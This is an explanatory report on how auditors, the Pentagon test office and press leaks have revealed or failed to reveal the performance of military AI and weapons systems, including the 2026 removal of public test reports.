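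The Pentagon and the contractors called the findings irrelevant, according to the same article, because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. It had picked Raytheon's kill vehicle and stopped funding Boeing's in 2000. But the next tests provided little evidence that Raytheon's could recognise a warhead among many decoys. GAO's companion report for Markey, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), records that the first three interception attempts used only the mock warhead and one large balloon, instead of the planned nine objects. Not counting the launch system that carried the objects, a random choice would have been right half the time rather than one time in nine. Officials said they had followed an outside panel, which thought that hitting a warhead was hard enough without decoys. Raytheon had wanted to keep all nine objects.

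In a letter dated 19 December 2005 attacking GAO's work, Ghoshroy wrote that the team had found evidence of skewed results, but that GAO's lawyers had changed Berman's question from whether the contractors had falsified data to whether they had disclosed the problems. He also doubted that the August conversation had taken place, because the account of it relied on one Nichols manager's memory and Nichols was still asking for explanations the following March. After internal reviews, the head of GAO apologised to Berman for not telling him clearly about the new question, but left the report unchanged. Ghoshroy was involved in the dispute and had approved the report, so his account of his colleagues' motives needs caution. His point about the changed question is easier to accept because GAO admitted it.

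He also describes a check that might have settled the matter. Nichols had the software and the raw signals, and lacked only part of the reference data. In 2001, two Nichols scientists estimated that they could finish the analysis in a few weeks for at most $50,000, compared with about $100 million for the test. A project official declined to order the work but did not object to GAO paying for it, and GAO never did. Nichols staff later told Ghoshroy that TRW had not sent the revised reference data despite several requests. Without those data, even experts who had the software could not tell whether it worked.

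Some whistleblowers have simpler evidence. A witness can testify to a missing test, for example, without analysing any signals. In the 1980s workers at Northrop told the Air Force about faked tests of cruise missile guidance systems. The resulting indictment alleged that the company had not performed some tests at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Something Was Terribly Wrong'*.

### Lincoln Laboratory and the end of the suit

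Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society also questioned the expert team's independence. They told GAO that the team's members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the programme, and that a panel should include critics as well as supporters. The official who had commissioned the review said he wanted people who already knew the subject and could work quickly. Ghoshroy saw a more specific conflict of interest. TRW had told the Justice Department that its software drew on concepts developed by Lincoln Laboratory, among others, so the laboratory was helping to judge methods it had helped develop.

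Postol accused the laboratory of covering up evidence against TRW, and MIT, which runs the laboratory, opened an inquiry (Government Executive, *University investigates possible missile defense study cover-up*, 2003). The provost received the inquiry's report just before Christmas 2002. MIT News (2003) explained that the proceedings were confidential to protect the people involved while the allegations remained unproven. In *MIT's Missile Defense Cover-Up* (2008), Postol was still accusing the university of concealing fraud.

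The government had moved to end Schwartz's suit by claiming the state secrets privilege, which it can do even when it is not a party to a case. The judge decides whether the claim is valid and then whether the case can continue without the secret evidence. Dismissal is a real risk in disputes about weapons, though the Congressional Research Service (2011) explains that it is not automatic. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the makers of a Navy frigate's missile defences, which had allegedly failed to stop an attack. Judge Winter wrote that the privilege prevented the plaintiff from offering enough evidence to make even a basic case.

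On 7 February 2003, Berman and Grassley objected to the government's motion in *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003). Berman argued that a court could hear at least some of the allegations without secret documents, because GAO's report was unclassified and the Pentagon had reviewed it. The court nevertheless dismissed the suit on national security grounds by December 2005, when Ghoshroy mentioned the dismissal. Schwartz also lost a separate suit against Raytheon. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that she had not shown how the parties could argue the case without secret material.

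Berman's argument was strong on what the companies had told the Pentagon, much of which GAO had already published, but weaker on whether the software worked. To decide whether it worked, the court would have needed data on the expected infrared features of warheads and decoys, which could also help an enemy build better decoys.

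## Auditors' reports on the Pentagon's AI programmes

GAO examined what TRW had told the Pentagon about its missile-defence software, but did not run the software. Reviews of the Pentagon's AI programmes have mostly worked the same way. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general have published a lot about unfilled posts, overdue policies and unwritten procedures, but very little about what any AI model did. This is partly because of how audits are conducted.

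### From a request to a public report

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, took a little over two years. In a report on the 2025 defence bill, a Senate committee had asked GAO to review, among other things, how the Pentagon was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. GAO therefore looked for guidance, oversight bodies and staff; nobody had asked it to check whether a particular target-recognition model worked.

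Auditors can also take months to begin work on a request. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of how the Pentagon prepares troops for deployments inside the United States. Senators had asked for it in October 2025.

Auditors then collect documents and interview officials. They have a right only to records that exist, so for anything unrecorded they depend on what officials tell them. GAO started work in September 2024 and surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It updated some of its information in early 2026. The survey answers were at least 14 months old when the public could first read the report.

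The department then comments on the draft, which adds weeks but can also make the report more accurate. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), on an augmented-reality headset, records that the auditors revised three pages in response to the Army's comments.

Depending on the security review, the public may receive the whole report, a version with passages blacked out, or only a title and a date. The inspector general has slightly more say in what is released than GAO, which must leave the decision to the department. The audited office proposes what to protect as controlled unclassified information, but if its comments are insufficient, the inspector general marks the report based on his own staff's assessment.

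### The office for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan with 64 tasks in 2022. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) writes the guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the work. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office down a level, so it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

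A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, for the part of the AI office that runs the responsible AI programme. By February 2026 the office had filled three, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during the reorganisation.

GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to solve common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty finding out how others handled oversight while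 it was setting up its own. The council has met again since, but GAO warned that it could lapse a second time because it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

GAO's staff were already at work when the council stopped meeting, but GAO did not publish its account of the lapse until nearly two years after the lapse began and 14 months after it ended.

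In the survey, each of the ten components answered questions about one AI system or project. These included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nine components had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

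In seven of the ten cases GAO examined, officials expected somebody to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment. In the other three, they did not know whether anybody would. GAO warned that these cases cannot represent the whole department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

The vacancies, which got most of the attention, are weak evidence that any system is unsafe, because the components carry out most of the work themselves. The three "don't know" answers seem more worrying. If nobody checks and stores what a model produces after deployment, a later auditor will have no log to request. In related answers, an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, and the Marine Corps said that the responsible AI tools were not available on its classified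 systems.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but GAO set no deadline. The agreement does not guarantee that the staffing problem will be fixed, because officials had already said they did not expect to hire.

The Pentagon has also been slow to act on earlier recommendations. GAO had told it to put someone in charge of identifying who belongs to its AI workforce. The Pentagon sent a plan for doing so in August 2024, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open. In the October 2026 report, GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations of this kind.

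The department's priorities have also changed. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force. According to GAO, the strategy also states that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An office that helps the services find risks before they deploy a system could fit into this strategy, but the emphasis on speed gives the department little reason to fill the office's seven vacant positions.

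### What soldiers thought of the headset

The inspector general's audit of the IVAS headset was much faster. It ran from October 2021 to February 2022, and the report came out that April. IVAS projects maps, sensor images and other information into a soldier's line of sight. AI is only a small part of the headset, but the audit shows how a report's most useful evidence can be missing from the public version.

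Soldiers tested the headset in April 2021 and filled in a survey. The auditors selected 56 of the questions, classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative, and calculated the share of each. They grouped the results under six needs: communications, lethality, mobility, protection, awareness of the surroundings and survivability. The Army had used such surveys to improve the headset, but had never decided what share of soldiers had to find it acceptable. The auditors warned that buying it without soldiers' acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion.

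The public version blacks out the results for all six needs. It reveals only that the surveys showed "both positive and negative user acceptance". The central warning is that soldiers may not want to use the headset or may not use it as intended, but the rest of the sentence after "because" is missing. The auditors also seem to have blacked out the date of the next major test, June 2022, on one page and printed it on another. None of this was classified. The cover marks the report as controlled unclassified information, in a category for general procurement. Army Times (2022) noted that the soldiers' feedback was missing from the released version.

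Army officials "hotly disagreed" with the conclusion, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The assistant secretary in charge of Army purchasing objected that $21.88 billion was the contract's ceiling over ten years, including possible sales to other services and foreign governments. This objection is fair. The auditors answered that the Army might still spend the whole amount, but that does not mean it is likely to.

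He was less convincing on soldiers' acceptance of new equipment. He argued that Army rules already covered it, but also that it is hard to measure objectively, because soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. Soldiers may well come to accept new equipment, but if the Army sets no threshold in advance, officials can treat almost any survey result as good enough.

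All three of the auditors' recommendations were unresolved when the report came out. Congress was already holding back $350 million until the Army completed more testing. The blacked-out answers may have pointed to the physical impairments that Representative Wittman disclosed a year later, but readers of the audit could not tell.

### Project Maven and the AI office

Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, uses AI to detect and identify objects in images and video. The DoD Inspector General has evaluated it at least three times. The first report, *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019), is classified. The office lists its title and date online and invites readers to file a freedom-of-information request. A joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven followed in February 2026 and is also classified,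 according to a later memo by the DoD Inspector General.

The public can read most of the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). The office started it on its own initiative, as a follow-up to the 2019 evaluation, to find out whether officials had properly supervised four contracts and one research agreement. The evaluators found that they had, but that they had improvised many of their methods without writing them down. The evaluators worried that this knowledge would be lost when staff left or the project moved to another part of the government. They closed their recommendation to the Maven team after the team sent them written procedures.

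The evaluators confirmed that Maven's managers inspected the algorithms' performance in every round of testing and fielding, so the managers had evidence of how the models behaved. The evaluators studied contracts, invoices, progress reports and letters of appointment, and interviewed officials remotely because of the pandemic, but they used no computer-processed data. The public text of their report gives no error rate and no example of an object that Maven missed or misidentified.

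Timing is another problem. The evaluation lasted a year, and the developers produced an improved algorithm every six months. Even if the evaluators had tested a model themselves, the Pentagon would probably have replaced it before the report came out.

The same evaluation summarises a June 2020 audit, which found that four Pentagon components and two contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects against cyber threats. The evaluators' concern about lost knowledge also applied beyond Maven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon was among the agencies whose policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI.

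The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) was meant to cover both the AI office's policies and the AI it bought and developed, but the evaluators limited it to strategy and policy after finding that the policies were overdue. The directive defining the office's role was due by June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the number of people who had to agree and a shortage of staff to publish policies. The evaluators wrote that they would consider looking at products another time.

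### Why so little about behaviour?

These reports support the claim that audits reveal missing staff, rules and records far more often than they reveal how a model behaved. The ten below come from both watchdogs and span seven years, but they are not a complete list.

| Review | What the public learned | What it learned about a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Inspector General, 2019: Maven | Title and date | Nothing |
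| DoD Inspector General, 2020: AI data | Uneven protection against cyber threats | Nothing |
| DoD Inspector General, 2022: Maven contracts | Good supervision, unwritten procedures | Only that managers inspected it |
| DoD Inspector General, 2022: Army headset | No threshold for soldiers' acceptance | Nothing; soldiers' ratings of the headset blacked out |
| GAO, 2022: AI strategy | No regular process for updating the strategy | Nothing |
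| GAO: AI workforce | No full definition of who belongs to it | Nothing |
| DoD Inspector General, 2024: AI office | Overdue plan and policies | Nothing; products dropped from the evaluation |
| DoD Inspector General, February 2026: Maven's integration | Title and date | Nothing |
| GAO, April 2026: AI purchases | No duty to collect lessons | Nothing |
| GAO, October 2026: responsible AI | Vacancies, lapsed council, unfinished tasks | Only whether respondents expected monitoring |

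One explanation is that auditors need a standard to compare their findings with, such as a law, a plan or a contract. If no document specifies how often a target-recognition model may be wrong, an auditor who learns its error rate cannot call the model a failure, and can report only that the standard is missing. Measuring performance is also largely the responsibility of the Pentagon test office, whose staff cuts GAO has reviewed, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

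Secrecy also hides some of what auditors find. The headset auditors analysed how well the equipment served its users, but the public could not read that part. The two classified Maven evaluations may contain a great deal about the models. The claim therefore holds for what audits reveal to the public, but it may not hold for what auditors know or tell members of Congress with the right clearances.

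Auditors can also study how a system behaves. GAO examined the Patriot's clock error in detail, but it was investigating a known failure and had the program code. Audits of less secret uses of AI might also be more informative. In September 2025 the DoD Inspector General began evaluating how effectively the military had introduced AI into the medical prescreening of recruits. To do this properly, the evaluators would need to know how often the software gets a recruit's medical history wrong.

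### The inspector general since January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen of his counterparts in other departments. The White House cited "changing priorities" in its emails. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken this law, but she did not reinstate Storch and the others who had sued, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again.

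The DoD Inspector General kept publishing reports. In December 2025 it reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had broken Pentagon policy by using a personal phone to send sensitive information about strikes in Yemen over Signal. The Pentagon called the report an exoneration. In May 2026 the office published an evaluation of the department's plan for reducing civilian harm, and its *Project Announcement* (2026) of 29 June opened a follow-up on earlier AI recommendations. That November, the office listed fraud and the Pentagon's failure to pass a financial audit among the department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*, 2026).

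This output is good evidence that the dismissal did not silence the office, but it shows little about how the office chose its subjects, because outsiders cannot see any audits that a cautious inspector general decided not to start.

Hegseth explained his changes to complaint handling in a speech to senior officers on 30 September 2025, while the office was still investigating his messages. He said the complaints system had been "weaponized" and that complainers and poor performers were using it to hold up careers, which made commanders afraid to enforce standards. The changes would probably have made little difference to the Maven contract evaluation, because the office began it on its own initiative. They matter more for misbehaviour that no auditor is looking for. Perhaps only two or three engineers on a project would recognise that a model had learned the wrong thing, and they would now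 have to put their names to the complaint.

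## The Pentagon test office and the removal of its public reports

GAO and the inspector general seldom report how a system performs, but the Pentagon test office's job is to do so. For years, anyone could read a summary of its findings online, including entries on drones that fly themselves. In July 2026, the office removed the links to these reports because, according to the Pentagon, AI had made the reports dangerous.

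### Why Congress created the office

Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons had turned out not to work. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed embarrassingly in tests, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has long defended the test office. The Senate approved the measure 91 to 5, and Republicans Newt Gingrich and Dick Cheney backed the idea in the House, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015).

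In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, in which testers attack a vehicle or aircraft with the kinds of weapons it is likely to face. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

Most weapons go through developmental testing first. Engineers, who may work for the manufacturer, check whether the design meets its specifications, often on a prototype. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that in operational testing, testers use weapons built to the final design in the production factory, maintain them with the manuals that troops will get, and try them in realistic conditions. The law bars the manufacturer from taking part, so that it cannot influence the result. Operational testing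 matters for AI because a drone might recognise every tank in its manufacturer's pictures but miss the ones under camouflage nets in an exercise.

The office then judges whether a unit equipped with the weapon can carry out its missions (effectiveness), whether the weapon is reliable, safe and easy enough to use (suitability), and whether it can survive an attack. As officials pointed out in a CNN report that KTVZ carried, the office can't stop a programme that does badly, so its influence depends on whether the defense secretary, Congress and the public read its reports.

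The law requires the director to report to Congress every year. If the report is classified or contains controlled unclassified information, the director must also send a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". A second law requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website, according to POGO.

### What readers could learn from the 2025 report

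The test office (DOT&E) issued its latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report*, in March 2026. It covers the year to 30 September 2025. The office had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems that year, and it rated four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. In the previous nine years it had rated 89 of 167 systems (53 percent) effective. Eleven systems are too few to prove that American weapons are getting worse, but outsiders can raise the question because the figures are public.

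The entry on the Army's Air Launched Effects covers AI-enabled drones that an aircraft releases in flight to find enemy air defences, act as decoys or attack. They can work as a swarm, and are supposed to reassign tasks among themselves when the swarm loses or gains a drone. They carry out their missions "without requiring direct intervention from a manned operator". The test office began overseeing the programme in February 2023. The Army planned an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it "due to technology immaturity". In July 2025 the Army moved the drones to a procurement route for urgent needs, and the test office stopped overseeing them.

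A reader could learn from two pages that the Army had considered the drones too immature to demonstrate, and that about a year later it chose a faster route that the test office no longer monitored. The entry does not specify what was immature, which could have been the software that divides up the tasks, the aircraft, or the radio links. It contains no results because the demonstration never took place.

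The entry on the Indirect Fire Protection Capability describes the Army's tests of a prototype from July to November 2024. The system is a ground launcher for shooting down aerial threats, and like the Patriot it depends on networked software. Most of the tests were supposed to be simulated engagements, but the simulation failed to model the missile's flight in most of them, so the office had to judge effectiveness from two live missile tests. The launcher and its command centre had frequent communications faults, and the soldiers completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reloading vehicles broke down. In the same fiscal year, the Army sent prototypes to South Korea.

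Soldiers defeated "a subset of threats", but the public report omits the most important details, which are what those threats were and how often the soldiers succeeded. It refers readers to a classified report of April 2025 for both. The two entries reveal more about what the Army failed to test than about how well its equipment works, but they are still useful to outsiders. In Pozen's terms, the entry turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because it discloses that a classified report exists and roughly when the office finished it. A member of Congress can then demand to see that report, and a reporter can request it.

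Patriot batteries have helped defend Ukraine against Russian attacks, but DOT&E wrote in the report that it "does not have access to the U.S. Army's data to assess Patriot's performance", so 35 years after the Gulf War, the Pentagon's testers still could not check the Army's claims about the Patriot in a major war.

### The cuts of May 2025

By the time the report came out, the office was much smaller. Hegseth expected the cuts he ordered on 27 May 2025 to save more than $300 million a year. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he argued in his memo that functions the law did not require were making it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. His argument has some merit, since each service already has its own testers. But the test office is independent of the services, while their own testers "ultimately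 answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft in *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

Critics suspected another motive. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense told Military Times it was "suspicious" that officials had cut the office before asking for a much larger defence budget. He mentioned Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that he expects to do badly in realistic tests. The Pentagon denied that the cuts were related to Golden Dome.

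Accounts of the cuts give very different staff numbers, partly because they count different things:

| Staff numbers | What they count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 126, then 30 | Authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones | Senator Elizabeth Warren's office |
| 106 | Civilians actually in those 126 posts in May 2025 | Breaking Defense |
| 89, then 30, then 45 | Civilian posts listed by section in May 2025, June 2025 and January 2026 | GAO |
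| About 94, then 46 | Total staff; the target was 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader | News reports from May 2025 |

The first row comes from a letter to Hegseth that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published and whose numbers came from GAO. GAO's table also describes its figures as authorised civilian posts, but the posts it lists for May 2025 add up to only 89. Vacancies cannot explain the whole difference, since 106 of the 126 posts were filled. According to all the sources, the memo left 30 civilian posts and the office later recovered some of the losses.

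GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), requested by a Senate committee and published on 30 June, examined the consequences. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes but reduced its capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The order had also stopped work under a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that stores the office's test data. For about two months, this disrupted the staff's access to the data they needed to judge weapons.

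The office's oversight list, which names the programmes whose testing it supervises, had contained between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the four previous years. GAO reported that it fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO counted a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it compared lists from different dates. Not all the removals were due to the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office dropped a family of Army trucks in March 2025, two months before Hegseth's memo, because their tests were complete. In other cases it decided that it no longer needed to oversee a programme, and those decisions are harder for outsiders to assess.

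The list also omits most of the weapons the Pentagon is developing on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly put these programmes under the office's supervision. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic tests. The Army's drone swarm started on the fast track and was on the oversight list until the Army changed its acquisition route again.

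GAO described a risk that troops would receive weapons with undetected faults, but it did not confirm any case in which this had happened. A lack of confirmed cases is to be expected if nobody had run the tests that would reveal the faults, and GAO warned of "undocumented" shortfalls. The public can't learn from an annual report about a fault that the office never looked for.

The cuts may also have made AI-enabled systems harder to evaluate. The office abolished two directorates, one of which handled emerging technologies, policy and strategic initiatives. In its annual report, the office calls for more people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of these systems. It also wants to build diagnostics into software so that testers can find problems early. These could supply the logs that auditors often lack.

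### The removal of the links

In July 2026 DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed annual reports going back to 2000, as well as an oversight list that the office had approved for public release in May. On 30 July the office removed the links to the annual reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, had ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon moved the reports to a restricted network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military personnel, Pentagon employees and some contractors.

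POGO found that on 17 August the reports and oversight lists were still on the same Pentagon website, where anyone who knew a file's address or could find it with a search engine could open it. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not deny this. POGO then built an archive with links to all the annual reports and oversight lists it could find.

The archive of oversight lists will be harder to keep complete than the archive of annual reports, because the office updates the lists at irregular intervals and a missing one is harder to notice. Readers can compare two lists to see which programmes the office has stopped overseeing. If any lists are missing, the office could add and remove a programme between annual reports without outsiders noticing.

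### Does AI make old reports dangerous?

The Pentagon argues that individually harmless facts can be harmful when combined. It warned that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and critical infrastructure, Responsible Statecraft reported. In another statement, it called the removal a proactive way to strengthen operational security.

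There is a serious case for removing the reports. Foreign intelligence services could always read them, but connecting 25 years of entries would have taken analysts a lot of time. An AI system can read the whole collection quickly, connect each weapon with the radars and networks it depends on, and update the results as new information comes out. Governments and armed groups with few analysts could do this too. Officials who cleared a single report for release in 2010 had little reason to consider what an AI system could infer from the whole collection.

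A reader can combine facts in the fiscal 2025 report to get a rough idea of what might be weak in Guam's defences. The launcher entry mentions communications faults and cyber tests that "lacked operational realism", and says the Army plans to use the launcher to help defend the island. The chapter on missile defence adds that the project office for Guam's defences is short of test resources.

But a reader can do this without AI, because the facts about the launcher are on three consecutive pages. The office had already put the details most useful to an attacker, such as which threats the launcher could defeat, in a classified report. The Pentagon would have a better argument if it could show that AI had inferred something sensitive from the unclassified reports. In their letter, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked what analysis had led to the decision.

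The argument is also much weaker for old reports than for new ones. The old reports were public for years, so a competent intelligence service has had plenty of time to save them, and POGO's archive now makes them easy to find. Hiding the links mostly affects Americans who do not know where to look. Withholding future reports could still keep information from adversaries, but the Pentagon can instead move sensitive details to the classified version, as the office did with the launcher.

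The Pentagon's reasoning also has no obvious limit, since AI could combine facts from GAO audits, budget documents and congressional testimony. AI tools could also help a reporter or a congressional aide notice that a radar had shown the same fault in ten successive reports, so removing the collection takes away a new way of overseeing the Pentagon.

Hiding the reports does not prove that the weapons are bad, because an official who sincerely feared AI would hide reports on good weapons too. Some critics went too far, including Grazier, who told Responsible Statecraft that the need to hide the information was "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage". The ratings in the reports are much better evidence of how good the weapons are.

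### The law and the earlier disputes

POGO argued that the removal "appears to violate federal laws", and that a wish for better security could not override them. Warren and Norcross wrote that Congress had always intended the office to publish an unclassified report, and that the Pentagon had understood this for over 40 years. The clause they quote requires the director to send an unrestricted version to Congress, but does not mention a website. The duty to post reports comes from the second law. The Pentagon might rely on one of its exceptions, which covers information that the defense secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. The Pentagon has promised to keep meeting its legal obligations, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security*, a summary of a Federal News Network story. Still, a report does not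 seem free of "dissemination controls" if only people with a government card may open it.

The office previously kept its reports off its public website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though reporters and the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, its director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He later favoured putting the reports back online to hold programmes accountable. Around 2010 the office reversed the decision and posted its reports for fiscal 1999 to 2009, according to POGO's *The Pentagon Director of Test and Evaluation Annual Report for FY2010*.

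The closest precedent is the dispute over the fiscal 2021 report. The office marked many of its critical findings as controlled unclassified information and left them out of the public version. A coalition of groups protested to the director at the time, Nickolas Guertin, in a letter titled *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E's Annual Weapons Testing Report*. POGO then obtained and published the restricted version. Inside Defense reported that, according to this version, only 61 percent of F-35 fighters were available on average, below the Pentagon's goal.

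Both sides have a point about the F-35 figure, because an enemy planner and a taxpayer funding the fleet would both like to know how many fighters are ready to fly. The Pentagon stopped trying to restrict the reports after the public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft. The 2021 dispute concerned the contents of a single report, and the public could still read the rest. In 2026 the office removed the links to the whole collection, including reports that had been public for more than two decades.

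In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter because it considered some of the contents controlled unclassified information, Responsible Statecraft reported. According to Babel, GAO's annual assessments and the test office's reports had been the main public sources on large weapons programmes.

Congress has had little success getting explanations. It ordered the test office to report on the effects of the staff cuts within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, but the office still had not done so in May 2026. On 12 August, Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including when the office would restore the reports, and asked for answers by 26 August. On 31 August, Defense News reported that congressional leaders were still demanding answers and mentioned no reply. The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether future annual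 reports would appear only on the restricted network. The report for fiscal 2026 should be ready in early 2027.

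## Leaked accounts of drone boats and an Army command network

When the Pentagon does not publish a test result, someone who saw the test may tell a reporter about it. In 2025 such leaks revealed accidents with the Navy's drone boats, crashes of small aircraft made by the defence company Anduril, and security flaws in a network the Army is building to connect its soldiers and commanders. Most of the stories appeared within weeks, much sooner than an audit would have. They established what had happened better than they explained the causes.

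### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without people steering them. Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, according to Reuters. The American boats can cost a few million dollars each. Some run on autonomy software from a company other than the builder, and that software has to work with the boat's own controls.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen failed, rejecting their inputs and automatically idling, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The public learned of this about six months later from The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025).

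In a routine follow-up report seen by the newspaper, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. Such comments were unusual for this kind of report, according to the passage excerpted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

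On 18 June the Navy's acting chief, Admiral Jim Kilby, toured the Baltimore factory of BlackSea Technologies, which builds a 16-foot drone boat called the GARC. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) presented the visit as a chance to see how the company supports the fleet. Five days later, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

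The trade publication DefenseScoop reported the accident the following week in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A Navy spokesperson attributed it to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused the command. The Navy would not confirm that the unmanned vessel was a GARC. In August, four people told Reuters that BlackSea had built the vessel.

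In the July collision, a boat built by BlackSea rammed a stalled boat built by its rival Saronic. A person with direct knowledge blamed both the capsizing and the collision on software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Two people said the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The timing suggests that officials connected the software with the accident, but the Pentagon did not answer questions about either. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

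Reuters stated how many people supported each claim, which helps readers judge the story. Four people described the capsizing, two described the paused contract, and one anonymous person explained both accidents.

### Anduril's aircraft and the case for failing in tests

In late 2025 a military plane released an Altius, a winged drone made by Anduril, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Another Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* disclosed both crashes within the month, based on an Air Force test summary.

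Reuters also reported trouble with Anduril's Ghost, a drone that looks like a miniature helicopter. Anduril sent about 40 of them to Ukraine early in the war, where Russian jamming interfered with them and frustrated the soldiers using them. According to one person with direct knowledge, the company had misjudged how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first and that an updated model, the Ghost X, had solved them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian troops had stopped using some of Anduril's drones.

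Some of the evidence is favourable. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received. An American division praised the Ghost X's performance in several climates but wanted better power management in extreme cold. Ukraine's armed forces, which could have clarified the combat record, declined to comment because Ukrainian law restricts information about the effectiveness of weapons.

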